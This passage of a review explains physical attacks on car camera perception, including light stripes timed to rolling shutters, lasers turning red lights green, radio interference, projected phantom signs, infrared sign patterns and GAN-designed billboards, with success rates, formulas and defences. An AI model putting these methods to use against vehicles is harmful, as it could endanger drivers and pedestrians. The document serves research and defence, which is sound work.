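| Full system with the cable sensor | at least 89.5% in every drive | 83.2% |

The particular wrong sign is the most frequent one in the first two rows and "priority road", which the attacker chose, in the last two. Speeds of 20 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference. In the attacker's best drives, one particular wrong sign accounted for 94% of frames without access to the car and 97% with access.

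The attacker in these tests knew a lot about the classifier. Guo and colleagues trained it themselves, and even their black-box attacker could test patterns on it and see its confidence in each answer. They did not test whether the attack transfers to an unknown model. Some signs were also harder to attack. In a stationary test, the black-box patterns without the cable sensor never changed how the classifier labeled a yield sign, perhaps because of the sign's triangular shape.

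The attack also depends on lighting conditions. On a model road at one-tenth scale, the full system worked at all distances with exposures of 1/750 second or less. At 1/500 second it worked only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 second it never produced the intended sign. Guo and colleagues argue that car cameras need short exposures anyway to avoid motion blur. That is plausible by day, but cameras usually lengthen their exposure in the dark, and strong sunlight overpowers the LEDs, so the attack probably works best in moderate daylight.

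### A green stripe over a red light

A traffic light's meaning depends on its colour, so a single coloured stripe in the image may be enough to change it. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) aimed a pulsed laser directly at the camera. Each pulse lasted only while the shutter passed the rows that contained the traffic light, and put a green stripe over a red light or a red stripe over a green one. The stripe had to cover the whole traffic light, because the detector often missed one that was only partly covered.

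With everything stationary, Yan and colleagues tested the attack on five cameras and two open-source recognition systems, using a half-size traffic light. The systems identified red as green in 20.5% of attempts and green as red in 45.0%. In about a third of the attempts on a red light, they detected no traffic light at all. The most vulnerable camera, whose sensor is thought to be the one in Tesla cars, had rates of 30% for red to green and 86.25% for green to red.

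The researchers then tested a moving car, first with the laser inside it to make aiming easy. At 5 to 20 km/h, the recognition system got the colour wrong over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials, for more than a second in the best cases. Next, one of the researchers stood at the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the car, and aimed the laser by hand through a telescope. The beam was about 15 centimetres wide at 40 metres, which made it much easier to keep on the lens than GhostImage's projected picture. It stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 trials. The system mistook red for green in 16 of 38 trials (42%) and green for red in 9 of 50 (18%), whereas in the stationary tests it mistook green for red more often. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower overall success to unsteady aiming.

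The attacker also cannot see when a frame begins. If the traffic light is 60 rows high and the stripe 90 rows, in a frame of 1,088 rows, a stripe that starts at a random moment and then stays in place covers the whole light in only about 3% of cases. Yan and colleagues suggest a wider stripe, which is more likely to disrupt detection, or one that drifts slowly through the picture. A stripe drifting one row per frame would cover the light for about a second, but it could take more than half a minute to reach it.

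The researchers replayed their best sequences of wrong colours in a driving simulator. Apollo began to brake or drive off within half a second of a colour change. This shows how the software responds to a successful attack, but not how often a roadside attacker could achieve one.

Stripes can also hide objects. Guo and colleagues mention an earlier laser attack that spread them over the whole picture and made detectors miss up to 75% of the objects in it.

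### Flashes between exposures

Pulsed light can also spoil a high-dynamic-range picture, which the camera makes by merging several exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack* presents an attack called FLASH on cameras that take these exposures one after another. In one commercial sensor, the exposures last about 50, 6.25 and 0.8 milliseconds. A series of short flashes adds a different amount of light to each exposure.

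One common way of merging them divides the pixel value I_j of each exposure by the exposure time T_j and takes a weighted average:

E = Σ w_j · (I_j / T_j) / Σ w_j

Suppose three exposures have equal weights w_j, and a flash makes a spot look ten times as bright in one of them. The estimated brightness E rises from 1 to (1 + 1 + 10)/3 = 4. The next processing step, which compresses the brightness range for display, may darken the picture to compensate. The flash may instead overexpose the longest exposure, causing the software to discard it. The remaining exposures in this example received at most an eighth as much light, so the picture turns dark at night.

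The attacker doesn't need to know the exposure times or synchronise the lamp exactly with the camera, but this makes the result hard to predict. In a dimly lit room, the researchers placed a flashing lamp two metres from seven cameras and compared the pictures with those taken under a steady light of equal strength. An iPhone 16 Pro lost at least 80% of the brightness in 50.0% of frames, and a Wyze security camera did so in 33.7%. Three other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures, and a fourth lost contrast in parts of the scene.

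The comparison with steady light exaggerates the darkening, because a steady lamp brightens a dim room. In one test of the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 68.2 under steady light, 11.2 with no lamp and 9.0 under the flashes. Merging is not the only cause of the darkening, because the seventh camera took single exposures and still lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames compared with steady light, though it rarely lost 80%.

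An eighth camera was in the comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot. The car was parked, with the lamp three metres directly ahead. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter and glare surrounded them. When an object was in front of the car, openpilot's screen normally showed a blocked path in red, but it showed no path while the lamp flashed. The researchers could not see openpilot's internal outputs and do not claim that its object detection or planning failed.

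Daylight and distance weaken this attack. In a simulation with a stronger lamp four metres away, the picture lost 55% of its brightness at night but changed by only 2% in daylight. The effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in three quarters of a second.

### Radio interference behind the sensor

After the sensor records a picture, it sends the data to the processor row by row. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *GlitchHiker* that radio interference near this connection can corrupt a row. On the camera they examined most closely, the receiver detected the error, discarded the damaged row and wrote the next row in its place.

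This small shift can change the picture's colours because rows of blue and green filters usually alternate with rows of green and red ones. If row 200 goes missing, the processor treats every later row as the other kind. It reads green values as red or blue, and red and blue values as green, which usually turns that part of the picture purple. If row 400 is also lost, the order is correct again from there, so the purple band lies between the two missing rows. Losing two neighbouring rows does not change the colours. Pure greys also keep their colour, because their red, green and blue values are equal. The lost rows also leave a gap at the end of the image memory, where the bottom of an earlier frame remains visible.

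Jiang and colleagues produced such bands on all eight cameras they tried, including two dashcams. The range was between 1.5 and 8 centimetres with their standard antenna and a little over 30 centimetres with a directional one. They then pointed three cameras at a monitor displaying 100 driving scenes, added one band to each recording and ran four object detectors. Averaged over the detectors, at least one object disappeared in 77.2% of attacks, a false one appeared in 60.0%, and a real one changed category in 27.8%. These rates count any object in the picture. Hiding a particular car is harder, and the researchers give individual examples of such targeted attacks from an ideal set-up.

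They also attached a small battery-powered transmitter to the back of a dashcam in a vehicle. The recordings contained examples of hiding, creation and alteration, but the dashcam did not control the car. An attacker would need access to the vehicle, for example during a car wash or a service.

In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (AAAI 2025), Liao, Yan and colleagues studied how much such bands would harm the perception of traffic scenes. Their physical evidence is 300 pictures from an earlier study, in which researchers photographed 100 everyday images under real interference at three strengths. Liao and colleagues imitated the colour swap in software, with the same number of bands in the same places. They found no statistically significant difference between the accuracy that a dozen detectors lost with real bands and with simulated ones. This supports their imitation of the colours,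 but it doesn't show how many bands a transmitter would cause in a moving car.

All their results on traffic come from simulation. They took 10,000 driving images, left a quarter of them unchanged and added bands to the rest. Three networks had to find vehicles and mark the area where the car could drive. For vehicles, the score was average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. For the drivable area, it was the overlap between the marked area and the correct one. These are the scores of one network, HybridNets, in clear weather:

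| Simulated bands | Vehicle detection | Drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.908 |
| 1–6 | 0.647 | 0.889 |
| 7–12 | 0.439 | 0.842 |
| 13–20 | 0.250 | 0.790 |

With 13 to 20 bands, the three networks lost an average of 71% of their detection score on highways and 59% on city streets. Liao and colleagues suggest that the loss was smaller in cities because networks learn to use finer details in cluttered streets. Recognition of the drivable area suffered less, but even a small average drop can include a dangerous error. In one example, a network marked the oncoming lane as drivable.

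### From a chosen picture to a spoiled one

GhostImage can draw a recognisable sign because it can vary colours both across and down the picture, whereas stripes vary only from top to bottom. In GhostStripe's black-box version, the attacker sets the red, green and blue levels of 5 to 10 stripes, or 15 to 30 values in all. These are too few to draw a "priority road" sign, but they were enough to make a classifier output that label. *Rolling Colors* uses a single stripe of one colour. Radio interference lets the attacker choose the position and width of a band, but the colours inside it depend on the scene. With FLASH, the attacker can't even choose whether the picture becomes darker or brighter.

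Radio waves can give much finer control over another type of sensor, the CCD, although car cameras generally use CMOS sensors. According to Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025*, researchers at Zhejiang University used a method called GhostShot to insert greyscale or colour images of their choice into the pictures of 15 commercial CCD cameras.

An attack that gives less control over the image can sometimes be more dangerous. A green stripe over a red light could send a car into crossing traffic, while a detailed false sign might have little effect. But attacks with little control mostly cause errors that vary from frame to frame, which are easier for a tracker to filter out or a monitoring system to notice.

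### Countermeasures in the sensor

A global shutter exposes all rows at the same time, so flicker cannot produce stripes. A flash would still tint or brighten the whole frame. Guo and colleagues propose global-shutter sensors but note the extra cost and did not test one.

Yan and colleagues propose keeping the rolling shutter but exposing the rows in random order, or starting each frame at a random row. In their simulation of the first method, the laser's stripe broke up into single lines scattered over the picture. With the second method, the stripe would move to a new place in every frame, so it could cover a traffic light only occasionally. Both changes require a redesigned sensor.

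Longer exposures also blur the stripes, as tests of GhostStripe show, but they blur the road too. A car at 30 mph moves 1.3 centimetres in a millisecond and 5.4 centimetres during the 4-millisecond exposure that defeated the attack.

Software can defend against FLASH by checking the exposures before merging them and discarding one that is inconsistent with the others. The FLASH researchers tested this on 756 simulated night scenes in which only the longest exposure was corrupted. The check found the bad exposure every time, raised no false alarms on clean scenes and reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. But the prototype took 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. Harmless sudden changes of light might also trigger the check. The researchers also suggest shifting the timing of exposures slightly at random, but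 they did not test this. Some newer sensors capture bright and dark detail simultaneously, for example with divided pixels, and should be much less vulnerable to this attack.

Jiang and colleagues consider shielding the connection between sensor and processor the most effective first step against radio interference, but existing products are not shielded well enough to prevent it. Interference got into all five sealed consumer devices they tested, at distances of 1.5 to 7.5 centimetres, compared with about 8 centimetres for three open circuit boards.

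Jiang and colleagues also recommend better handling of transmission errors. If the receiver left a gap for a damaged row, the rows below it would keep their correct colours, and the attack would produce a missing line instead of a purple band. This would not stop the attack described in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which targets the analogue part of CMOS sensors. It alters the picture before the sensor turns it into digital data, so the usual digital checks do not detect the change.

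## What happens when light is thrown onto a sign or the road?

An attacker can also project light onto a surface in front of the car, such as a wall, a traffic sign or the road. This avoids the aiming problem of GhostImage, because every camera that faces the surface records the projection. The attacker also doesn't have to time the light to the camera's shutter. But people nearby may see the projection, and daylight can wash it out.

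### Phantoms on roads and billboards

In the simplest version, the attacker shows the car a picture of a person, a sign or a lane marking. This is a creation attack, and it requires no knowledge of the car's software. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) describes how two commercial driver-assistance systems (ADAS) reacted to such flat images, which the paper calls phantoms.

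One of the systems was the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device for existing cars. It is a Level 0 system, which displays speed limits and gives warnings but does not steer or brake. In an earlier study, *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The device read the signs from 5 to 16 metres away, as long as they were at least 16 centimetres across. It could read a sign projected for only 100 milliseconds.

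The device accepted signs in the wrong colours, even black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes, including a triangle and a star. It ignored 15 of the 21 mostly unrealistic speed limits that the researchers tried, although they concluded that it does not ignore such limits. It read 69, 71 and 88 as 60, 70 and 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. In the final test, a drone projected a sign onto a building, and the display in a passing car showed a limit of 90 km/h on a street where the limit was 30.

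The other system was Tesla's Autopilot, which can brake and steer. The researchers first tested a Model X with hardware version HW 2.5. On a closed road, they set its cruise control to 18 mph and projected a pedestrian onto the road ahead. The car treated the projection as an obstacle and slowed to 14 mph. In another test, it followed projected lane markings in an unsafe direction until the driver braked and took over, according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article that the university's security group, Cyber@BGU, reposted.

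For the billboard test, the team used the newer HW3 and placed a 42-inch television on a closed campus road. The television played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The half-second figure comes from the team's fuller description, but the project's website lists 125 milliseconds.

To find out how long a phantom has to last, the researchers showed the Tesla stop signs for 1 to 24 frames of a 24-frame-a-second video. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. The Mobileye device needed only an eighth of a second, according to Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reposted Wired article. At 30 mph, a car travels only 5.6 metres in 416 milliseconds.

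In these tests, a production car acted on a false image by itself, which is stronger evidence than a label on a video frame. But the tests were demonstrations on closed roads at low speed, so they do not show how often the car would brake or swerve in traffic. They are also old, and in 2023 the team was still reporting results only from HW 2.5 and HW3, so it is unknown from this work how Tesla's current hardware and software would respond.

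### What the manufacturers replied

Mobileye did not accept that its device had a flaw. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, Mobileye executives used the word "spoofing" only for inputs that a person would not recognise as an attack. In their view, the device had detected a picture of a street sign and correctly accepted it. They said a semi-autonomous car could use other information, such as GPS, to limit the effect of false signs.

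Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* reports that Tesla declined to comment on the first findings because the researchers had switched on experimental stop-sign recognition. The researchers replied that this did not affect the pedestrian and lane-marking tests, and they left the stop-sign test out of their paper at the time. After the later billboard test, Tesla told them that Autopilot is meant only for an attentive driver who is ready to take over.

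The Model X in these tests also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but the road was empty, so they had no pedestrian to detect. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to an obstacle even if only the camera detects it. Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Wired that such images would not fool cars with lidar, because lidar measures distance. Nassi answered that a car that ignores anything its other sensors miss will probably have some accidents. The team did not test a car with lidar. Recent Teslas rely on cameras alone, according to Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, so they have no other type of sensor to check a phantom against.

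### Telling a projection from an object

Nassi and colleagues also built a detector for phantoms, GhostBusters, which uses only the camera's picture. After the car's software has found a sign, four small networks examine it separately:

- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign masked out and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures such as bricks or leaves, which show through a projection.
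- The light network looks for unusual brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
- The depth network uses the movement between frames. As the car drives, nearby objects move across the picture faster than distant ones, while all parts of a projection on a flat wall move together.

Another network combines their results. Signs are flat, so depth alone is a weak clue, and the detector depends on the other three networks to judge them.

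Nassi and colleagues collected pictures of real signs on city streets at night and of phantoms projected onto nine different surfaces. They report that GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms in the test pictures without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Seven sign detectors accepted between 81.2% and 99.7% of the phantoms when unprotected, but less than 1% on average when GhostBusters was added. Each check took 1.2 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor.

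The detector raised no false alarms on the 5,108 test pictures. Even if all of them had shown real signs, that result would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 1,700. A car passes many signs, and each false alarm could make it ignore a real stop sign. The training pictures also contained only signs, and only phantoms made with a projector, so the results do not show how well the detector would handle a sign on a billboard, a projected pedestrian or false lane markings.

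In their 2019 study, Nassi and colleagues proposed a different defence, in which every real sign would carry a code containing a digital signature, the sign's type and its coordinates. A car could then reject any sign without a valid code. However, an attacker could copy the code from a sign elsewhere and falsify the car's GPS position to match. Signed codes also would not help against false pedestrians or lane markings.

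### Coloured light on a real sign

An attacker can project a pattern onto a real sign so that the software misreads or misses it. In *SLAP*, Martinovic and colleagues (2020) tried this on stop signs, attacking both object detectors and sign classifiers. The name stands for "short-lived adversarial perturbations", because the attacker can change the pattern or switch it off at any time.

The difficulty is that the sign's own colours affect the result. To a first approximation, the camera records for each colour

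recorded light = r · (A + P)

where r is the share of that colour that the surface reflects, A the ambient light and P the projected light. Suppose the red part of a stop sign reflects 50% of red light and 5% of blue, while its white letters reflect 80% of both. The surroundings supply 120 units of each colour, and the projector adds 300 units of blue. On the red part, the recorded blue rises from 6 to 21 units but stays well below the 60 units of red. On the letters, blue rises from 96 to 336, so they turn clearly blue. The projector cannot make a surface reflect a colour that the surface absorbs.

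Real cameras also process colours in ways that this formula leaves out. The SLAP attack therefore uses a projection model, which predicts the recorded colour from the surface colour and the projected one. As Zimmer and colleagues point out, the model applies only to a particular sign. In outline, the attacker then searches for the projection p that minimises

E[score for "stop sign" in t(m(x, p))]

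where x is the picture of the clean sign, m the projection model and t a random change of viewpoint or other conditions, as in expectation over transformation. The search can consider only patterns that the projector can actually produce on the sign.

Ambient light limits the effect of a projection. In the example above, if the surroundings supply 12,000 units instead of 120, the same projection raises the blue of the letters by only 2.5%. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide has an area of about 0.47 square metres. If the whole beam lands on the sign, a projector must deliver about 56 lumens to double the light on it at 120 lux, 1,900 lumens at 4,000 lux (the level at dusk in the GhostImage test) and 19,000 lumens at 40,000 lux (the level at noon). One of the projectors in the phantom tests was rated at 100 lumens, which explains why those projections were visible only at night.

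Zimmer and colleagues compared their infrared attack with SLAP at a light level of 120 lux. In simulation, their attack succeeded on all 100 pictures of stop signs, a result they describe as comparable to SLAP's. Because 120 lux is much darker than daylight, the comparison provides little evidence about driving by day.

A projection can cover the whole sign, while a sticker is usually confined to a small area. This helps projections evade SentiNet, a defence that looks for behaviour typical of adversarial patches. Martinovic and colleagues found that SLAP patterns do not behave this way. Adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data, worked better, reducing the attack's effectiveness by up to 80% even in conditions that favoured the attacker.

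### Why a camera records light that people cannot see

People see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres. The CMOS sensors in car cameras also respond to near-infrared light, from about 780 to 1,000 nanometres, according to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026). The sensor has no separate channel for this light, so the light adds to the values for red, green and blue. Depending on the sensor, it looks red, purple or magenta in the picture.

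An infrared filter in front of the sensor blocks this light. Zimmer and colleagues say that such a filter would completely hide their patterns from the classifier. But it would make the camera less useful in the dark, when infrared light helps it find lane markings, and it would add to the cost of every camera. Zimmer and colleagues also state that many modern cars, including the Tesla Model 3, have no such filter, and that some manufacturers choose infrared-sensitive cameras on purpose. They did not check this by attacking a production car. An attacker has to know whether the target car has a filter, because the attack fails if it does.

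Zimmer and colleagues also tried covering the sign with a film that absorbs infrared light, but this made the sign much harder to recognise in ordinary light. Newer sensors may eventually ease the conflict between natural colours by day and infrared sensitivity at night, since some designs are intended to provide both.

### Infrared patterns on traffic signs

In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), Nassi, Nassi and colleagues on the Ben-Gurion team suggested infrared projection as future work. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used infrared lasers to put large spots of light on traffic signs. Zimmer and colleagues explain that such spots can disrupt recognition but give the attacker too little control to choose which wrong sign the classifier outputs. Lasers can also injure eyes.

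In their 2025 study, Zimmer and colleagues replaced the laser with an infrared lamp that shines through a patterned mask. The mask blocks the light in small squares, which keep their normal colour in the camera's picture while the rest of the sign changes. For each colour channel c, they model the change as

IR_c = V_c + ρ_c · V_red

Here V_c is the value under ordinary light, V_red is the value of the red channel and ρ_c is the strength of the effect. If ρ is 0.6 for red, 0.3 for green and 0.4 for blue, a grey pixel with a value of 100 in every channel becomes 160, 130 and 140, which looks pink. Because the lamp's power is fixed, ρ shrinks as the ambient light gets stronger.

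A computer search determines where the squares go. It starts with a random arrangement, replaces some of the squares and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to the intended error. This is a black-box attack, but the attacker has to see the classifier's probabilities after each trial, and a car's dashboard does not show them. The search also uses expectation over transformation to account for changes in viewpoint, distance, brightness and motion blur.

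In simulations with German signs, the attack became much weaker between 3,000 and 4,000 lux. The table shows the share of images in which the classifier gave the intended answer.

| Ambient light on the sign | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Stop sign read as a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 76.4% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.6% | 73.4% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 69.2% |
| 3,000 lux | 81.4% | 57.2% |
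| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 15.1% |

For the physical tests, the researchers put the lamp two metres from a sign, in a basement and in a car park, with about 1,000 lux on the sign in both places. With a stationary camera 4 to 9 metres away, the attack averaged more than 90% in almost all positions. Then they mounted the camera at the rear-view mirror of a car and drove towards the sign from 30 metres away. These are the shares of video frames in which the attack worked:

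| Intended error | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower limit | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher limit | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign missed | 79.8% | 85.7% |

In one drive, the intended error lasted through 163 frames with a single interruption. A tracker is unlikely to filter out such a steady error. The hiding attack is less certain to succeed, because at 10 km/h the detector still found the sign in about a fifth of the frames. Apollo would rarely start tracking the sign from scattered detections, but it would from a few consecutive ones.

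The researchers measured these rates on models they chose themselves, using cropped pictures of the sign. Patterns built in simulation for one classifier caused errors in 56 to 77% of images when tried on another, compared with more than 95% on the original. The outdoor light level of 1,000 lux was also only a fortieth of the noon level in the GhostImage test. At night, headlights are unlikely to interfere, because European rules limit their light on a sign two metres high to about 22 lux at a distance of nine metres. The researchers saw no significant effect from headlights between 4 and 9 metres.

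Kühr and colleagues published a different infrared attack in June 2026. They mounted a rotating arm with infrared lights in front of a sign. The arm turns so fast that its lights appear to merge into a disc. Some advertising displays use the same effect, called persistence of vision, with visible light. The attacker can change the pattern remotely or switch it on only for a particular car.

The camera records the whole disc only if its exposure is long enough:

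t_exp ≥ 1 / f_rot

where t_exp is the exposure time and f_rot the number of rotations per second. At 50 rotations a second, the exposure has to last at least 20 milliseconds. With an exposure of 1/750 second, which was short enough for GhostStripe, the arm would have to turn 750 times a second. Kühr and colleagues therefore limit the attack to dawn and night-time, when cameras use long exposures. A camera that takes 30 frames a second cannot expose a frame for more than 33 milliseconds, so the arm needs at least 30 rotations a second even then.

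Kühr and colleagues tested two signs and 12 image-recognition models at distances of up to 20 metres, and reported high success rates across the test conditions. Some of the models were general image classifiers, and in the search for the best position on the sign, any answer other than "street sign" counted as an error. Causing such an error is easier than making a car read a stop sign as a particular speed limit.

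A defence against one kind of infrared light may not work against another. Sato and colleagues detected their laser attack by its speckle, a grainy pattern typical of laser reflections, but an ordinary lamp produces hardly any speckle. Zimmer and colleagues instead count the separate shapes on the sign, because the squares in their attack add many edges. With a stationary camera, this check reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% without rejecting any clean signs. From a moving car, 25.3% of attacked images still passed the check, and about 3% of clean ones were rejected. The best threshold fell from 22 shapes to 9, probably because distant signs show less detail, so a car would have to adjust the threshold as it approaches a sign.

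### Who would notice the attack?

A driver can see projected visible light but should not be able to see infrared. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the phantom researchers, said of the billboard attack that the driver "won't even notice at all", as Cyber@BGU reports. The team wrote an algorithm that hides the sign in an uninteresting part of an advertisement, but a driver looking at the billboard can certainly see a stop sign within half a second. Phantoms on the road are more conspicuous, and Ars Technica judged that most of those in the Tesla tests would not fool a typical driver. Seeing one may still not help if the car brakes before the driver understands why. Zimmer and colleagues infer from the wavelength that a sign under infrared light should look normal, but they did not test this with observers. The driver's only clues would then be the car's behaviour and perhaps a wrong speed limit on the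 dashboard.

A pedestrian can watch for longer and from closer. A drone with a projector would attract attention on a quiet street, and so would coloured light on a stop sign at dusk. However, the attacker can keep the light off until a car comes. The equipment for an infrared attack is easier to notice than the light. Zimmer and colleagues say their lamp is small enough to hide behind a bush or a junction box. The rotating arm is attached to the sign. Kühr and colleagues describe it as transparent while it spins, but a passer-by could see it whenever it stops.

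Nassi and colleagues claim that phantom attacks leave no evidence at the scene. This is true of the road or wall, which looks the same as before once the projector is off. But a hacked billboard may keep the altered video or a record of the intrusion, and an infrared lamp or rotating arm stays in place until someone removes it. The car may also hold evidence, but only if it saved its video, since these attacks work only when the camera captures the false image. An infrared pattern that no witness saw would appear in that video as a purple or red patch on the sign.

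## Can a printed roadside advertisement steer a car off course?

An end-to-end network that turns camera images into a steering angle learns from video of human driving, without being told which parts of the picture matter. It may therefore respond to a roadside advertisement that a human driver would ignore. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepBillboard* that anyone can rent a billboard and choose what it shows.

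*PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make prints meant to steer a car off course look like ordinary advertisements for McDonald's and the Apple Watch. It measured the attack's success by the steering error in degrees.

### How a GAN learns to make a picture

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of numbers into a picture. The discriminator looks at a picture and outputs a value D between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. The two networks train on the same quantity:

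L_GAN = log D(real picture) + log(1 − D(generated picture))

Training adjusts the discriminator to maximize L_GAN and the generator to minimize it. If the discriminator gives a real picture a score of 0.9 and a generated one 0.1, L_GAN is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.1), or −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator can only guess, both scores are 0.5 and L_GAN falls to −1.39. The discriminator then has to find subtler differences, which the generator learns to remove in turn, so nobody has to specify what makes a picture look real.

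An ordinary GAN starts from random numbers and learns from a large collection of real pictures. PhysGAN starts from numbers taken from a video of the road, and its only real picture is the advertisement the attacker wants to replace.

### Adding the steering error

PhysGAN combines the GAN with the steering model that the attacker wants to mislead. The steering model's image-processing layers act as an encoder that reduces a 20-frame video of the approach to a list of features. The generator uses these features to produce a rectangular sign, and the discriminator compares the sign with the original.

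The program also inserts the new sign into the video. It uses the positions of the original sign's four corners in each frame to stretch and tilt the new sign to fit, a step called perspective mapping. The steering model then processes both the original and the altered video. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the program uses them to calculate how each part of the sign affects the steering, and adjusts the generator accordingly.

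The adversarial part of the loss is

L_ADV = β · exp(−l / β)

where l is the difference between the model's outputs for the two videos, for instance the mean squared difference, and β is a constant that controls how quickly the term falls. With β set to 50 for illustration, and the same error in every frame, the values are:

| Steering error | l (squared degrees) | L_ADV |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 50.0 |
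| 5° | 25 | 30.3 |
| 10° | 100 | 6.8 |
| 15° | 225 | 0.6 |

Going from 5° to 10° lowers the term by 23.5, but going from 10° to 15° lowers it by only 6.2. Once the error is large, further increases hardly count. The complete loss is

L = L_GAN + λ · L_ADV

where λ sets the balance between looking like the original and disturbing the steering. The formula rewards the size of the error and not its direction, so the attacker doesn't choose which way the car turns.

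### One sign for every frame

A steering model produces a new angle many times a second, so it can correct an error in one frame at the next. The attacker therefore needs a single print to cause errors throughout the approach, while the sign grows in the picture, moves outwards and changes shape. A change to the design that helps the attacker at 20 metres may do nothing at 10, or may push the steering the other way.

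PhysGAN deals with this by calculating l over the whole video. If one sign causes a 20° error in one frame out of 20 and none in the others, its mean squared error is 20. A sign that causes a 6° error in every frame has a mean squared error of 36, so it scores higher.

Kong and colleagues compared PhysGAN with PhysFGSM, a simpler method that designs the sign from the middle frame alone. They inserted signs from both methods into seven recorded scenes of straight and curved roads, taken from three public collections. They tested three steering models: NVIDIA's Dave-2, and Cg23 and Rambo, which came from a competition run by the online school Udacity. The table gives the range over the seven scenes. The typical error is the root mean square, the square root of the mean squared error, which is never smaller than the plain average.

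| Steering model | PhysGAN, typical error | PhysGAN, largest error in one frame | PhysFGSM, typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 8.2–12.2° | 11.6–17.7° | 1.8–4.0° |
| Cg23 | 6.8–10.6° | 10.4–18.1° | 4.8–7.8° |
| Rambo | 6.5–12.1° | 10.4–21.9° | 2.3–5.4° |

PhysGAN did better than PhysFGSM in every scene, though sometimes only by a small margin against Cg23. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using all the frames, because PhysFGSM also changes the sign in a single step, while PhysGAN improves it over many. A third method, which could alter the entire picture, including the sky, usually caused larger errors than PhysGAN, but nobody could carry it out on a road.

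Signs with random noise and the unaltered signs had little effect, though some of the figures for them cannot be right. For the original sign in one scene, the paper gives a mean squared error of 3.06 and a largest error of 1.23°, but a mean squared error cannot exceed the square of the largest error, which is about 1.5 here. The errors from PhysGAN are so much larger that this doesn't change the overall conclusion.

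### Driving past a real board

For the physical test, Kong and colleagues pasted their prints onto an advertising board beside a straight lane. The paper gives the board's size as 48 by 72 feet, presumably a mistake for inches (about 1.2 by 1.8 metres). A person drove towards the board at 20 mph from 70 feet (21 metres) away while a camera recorded the approach. The researchers ran Dave-2 on the video afterwards.

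They list the steering error in 20 frames for each sign. These are the averages for each group of five, ignoring the direction of the error:

| Frames | Apple Watch sign, PhysGAN | McDonald's sign, PhysGAN | The two original signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2.5° | 1.1° | 0.4° and 0.8° |
| 6–10 | 3.9° | 1.5° | 1.1° and 0.5° |
| 11–15 | 9.9° | 4.6° | 0.6° and 0.8° |
| 16–20 | 12.6° | 12.0° | 0.5° and 0.7° |

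The error grows as the car approaches because the sign fills more of the picture. When the distance halves, the sign's area in the image quadruples, and so does the number of pixels that the attacker controls. In one recorded scene, the sign grew from 0.8% of the picture to 7.9%. The attack is therefore weakest when the car is far away, and the car has almost passed the sign by the time the attack is strong. The two signs also pushed the steering in opposite directions, as expected from a loss that ignores direction.

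The paper's best-known figures for PhysGAN, steering errors of 21.85° in digital tests and 19.17° in physical ones, are each the largest error in a single frame, according to its results. They are easy to misread because the introduction says that PhysGAN can mislead the "average steering angle" by up to those amounts. The 21.85° comes from a scene in which the typical error was 12.1°, so the plain average was no higher than that. The 19.17° occurred in the last of the 20 frames with the McDonald's sign, and the average across those frames was 4.8°. For the Apple Watch sign, the average was 7.2° and the maximum 13.63°.

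Kong and colleagues also compared PhysGAN with RP2, the method behind the 2018 stop-sign stickers, in road tests. RP2 was designed for classifiers, so they had to adapt it, and they used it with a single scene.

| Steering model | PhysGAN, typical and largest error | RP2, typical and largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 8.6° and 13.6° | 4.8° and 6.5° |
| Cg23 | 10.0° and 14.6° | 5.0° and 7.9° |
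| Rambo | 9.4° and 17.6° | 5.7° and 7.5° |

The typical error stayed below 2° when the board showed random noise or the original sign, so the effect came from the design of the pattern and not simply from a new print.

### A human at the wheel

In these tests the steering model did not influence the car, so Kong and colleagues added what they call an online driving test. Because they had no self-driving car, a person drove at 5 mph and turned the wheel by hand, approximately following the calculated errors. Each second of driving represented one frame.

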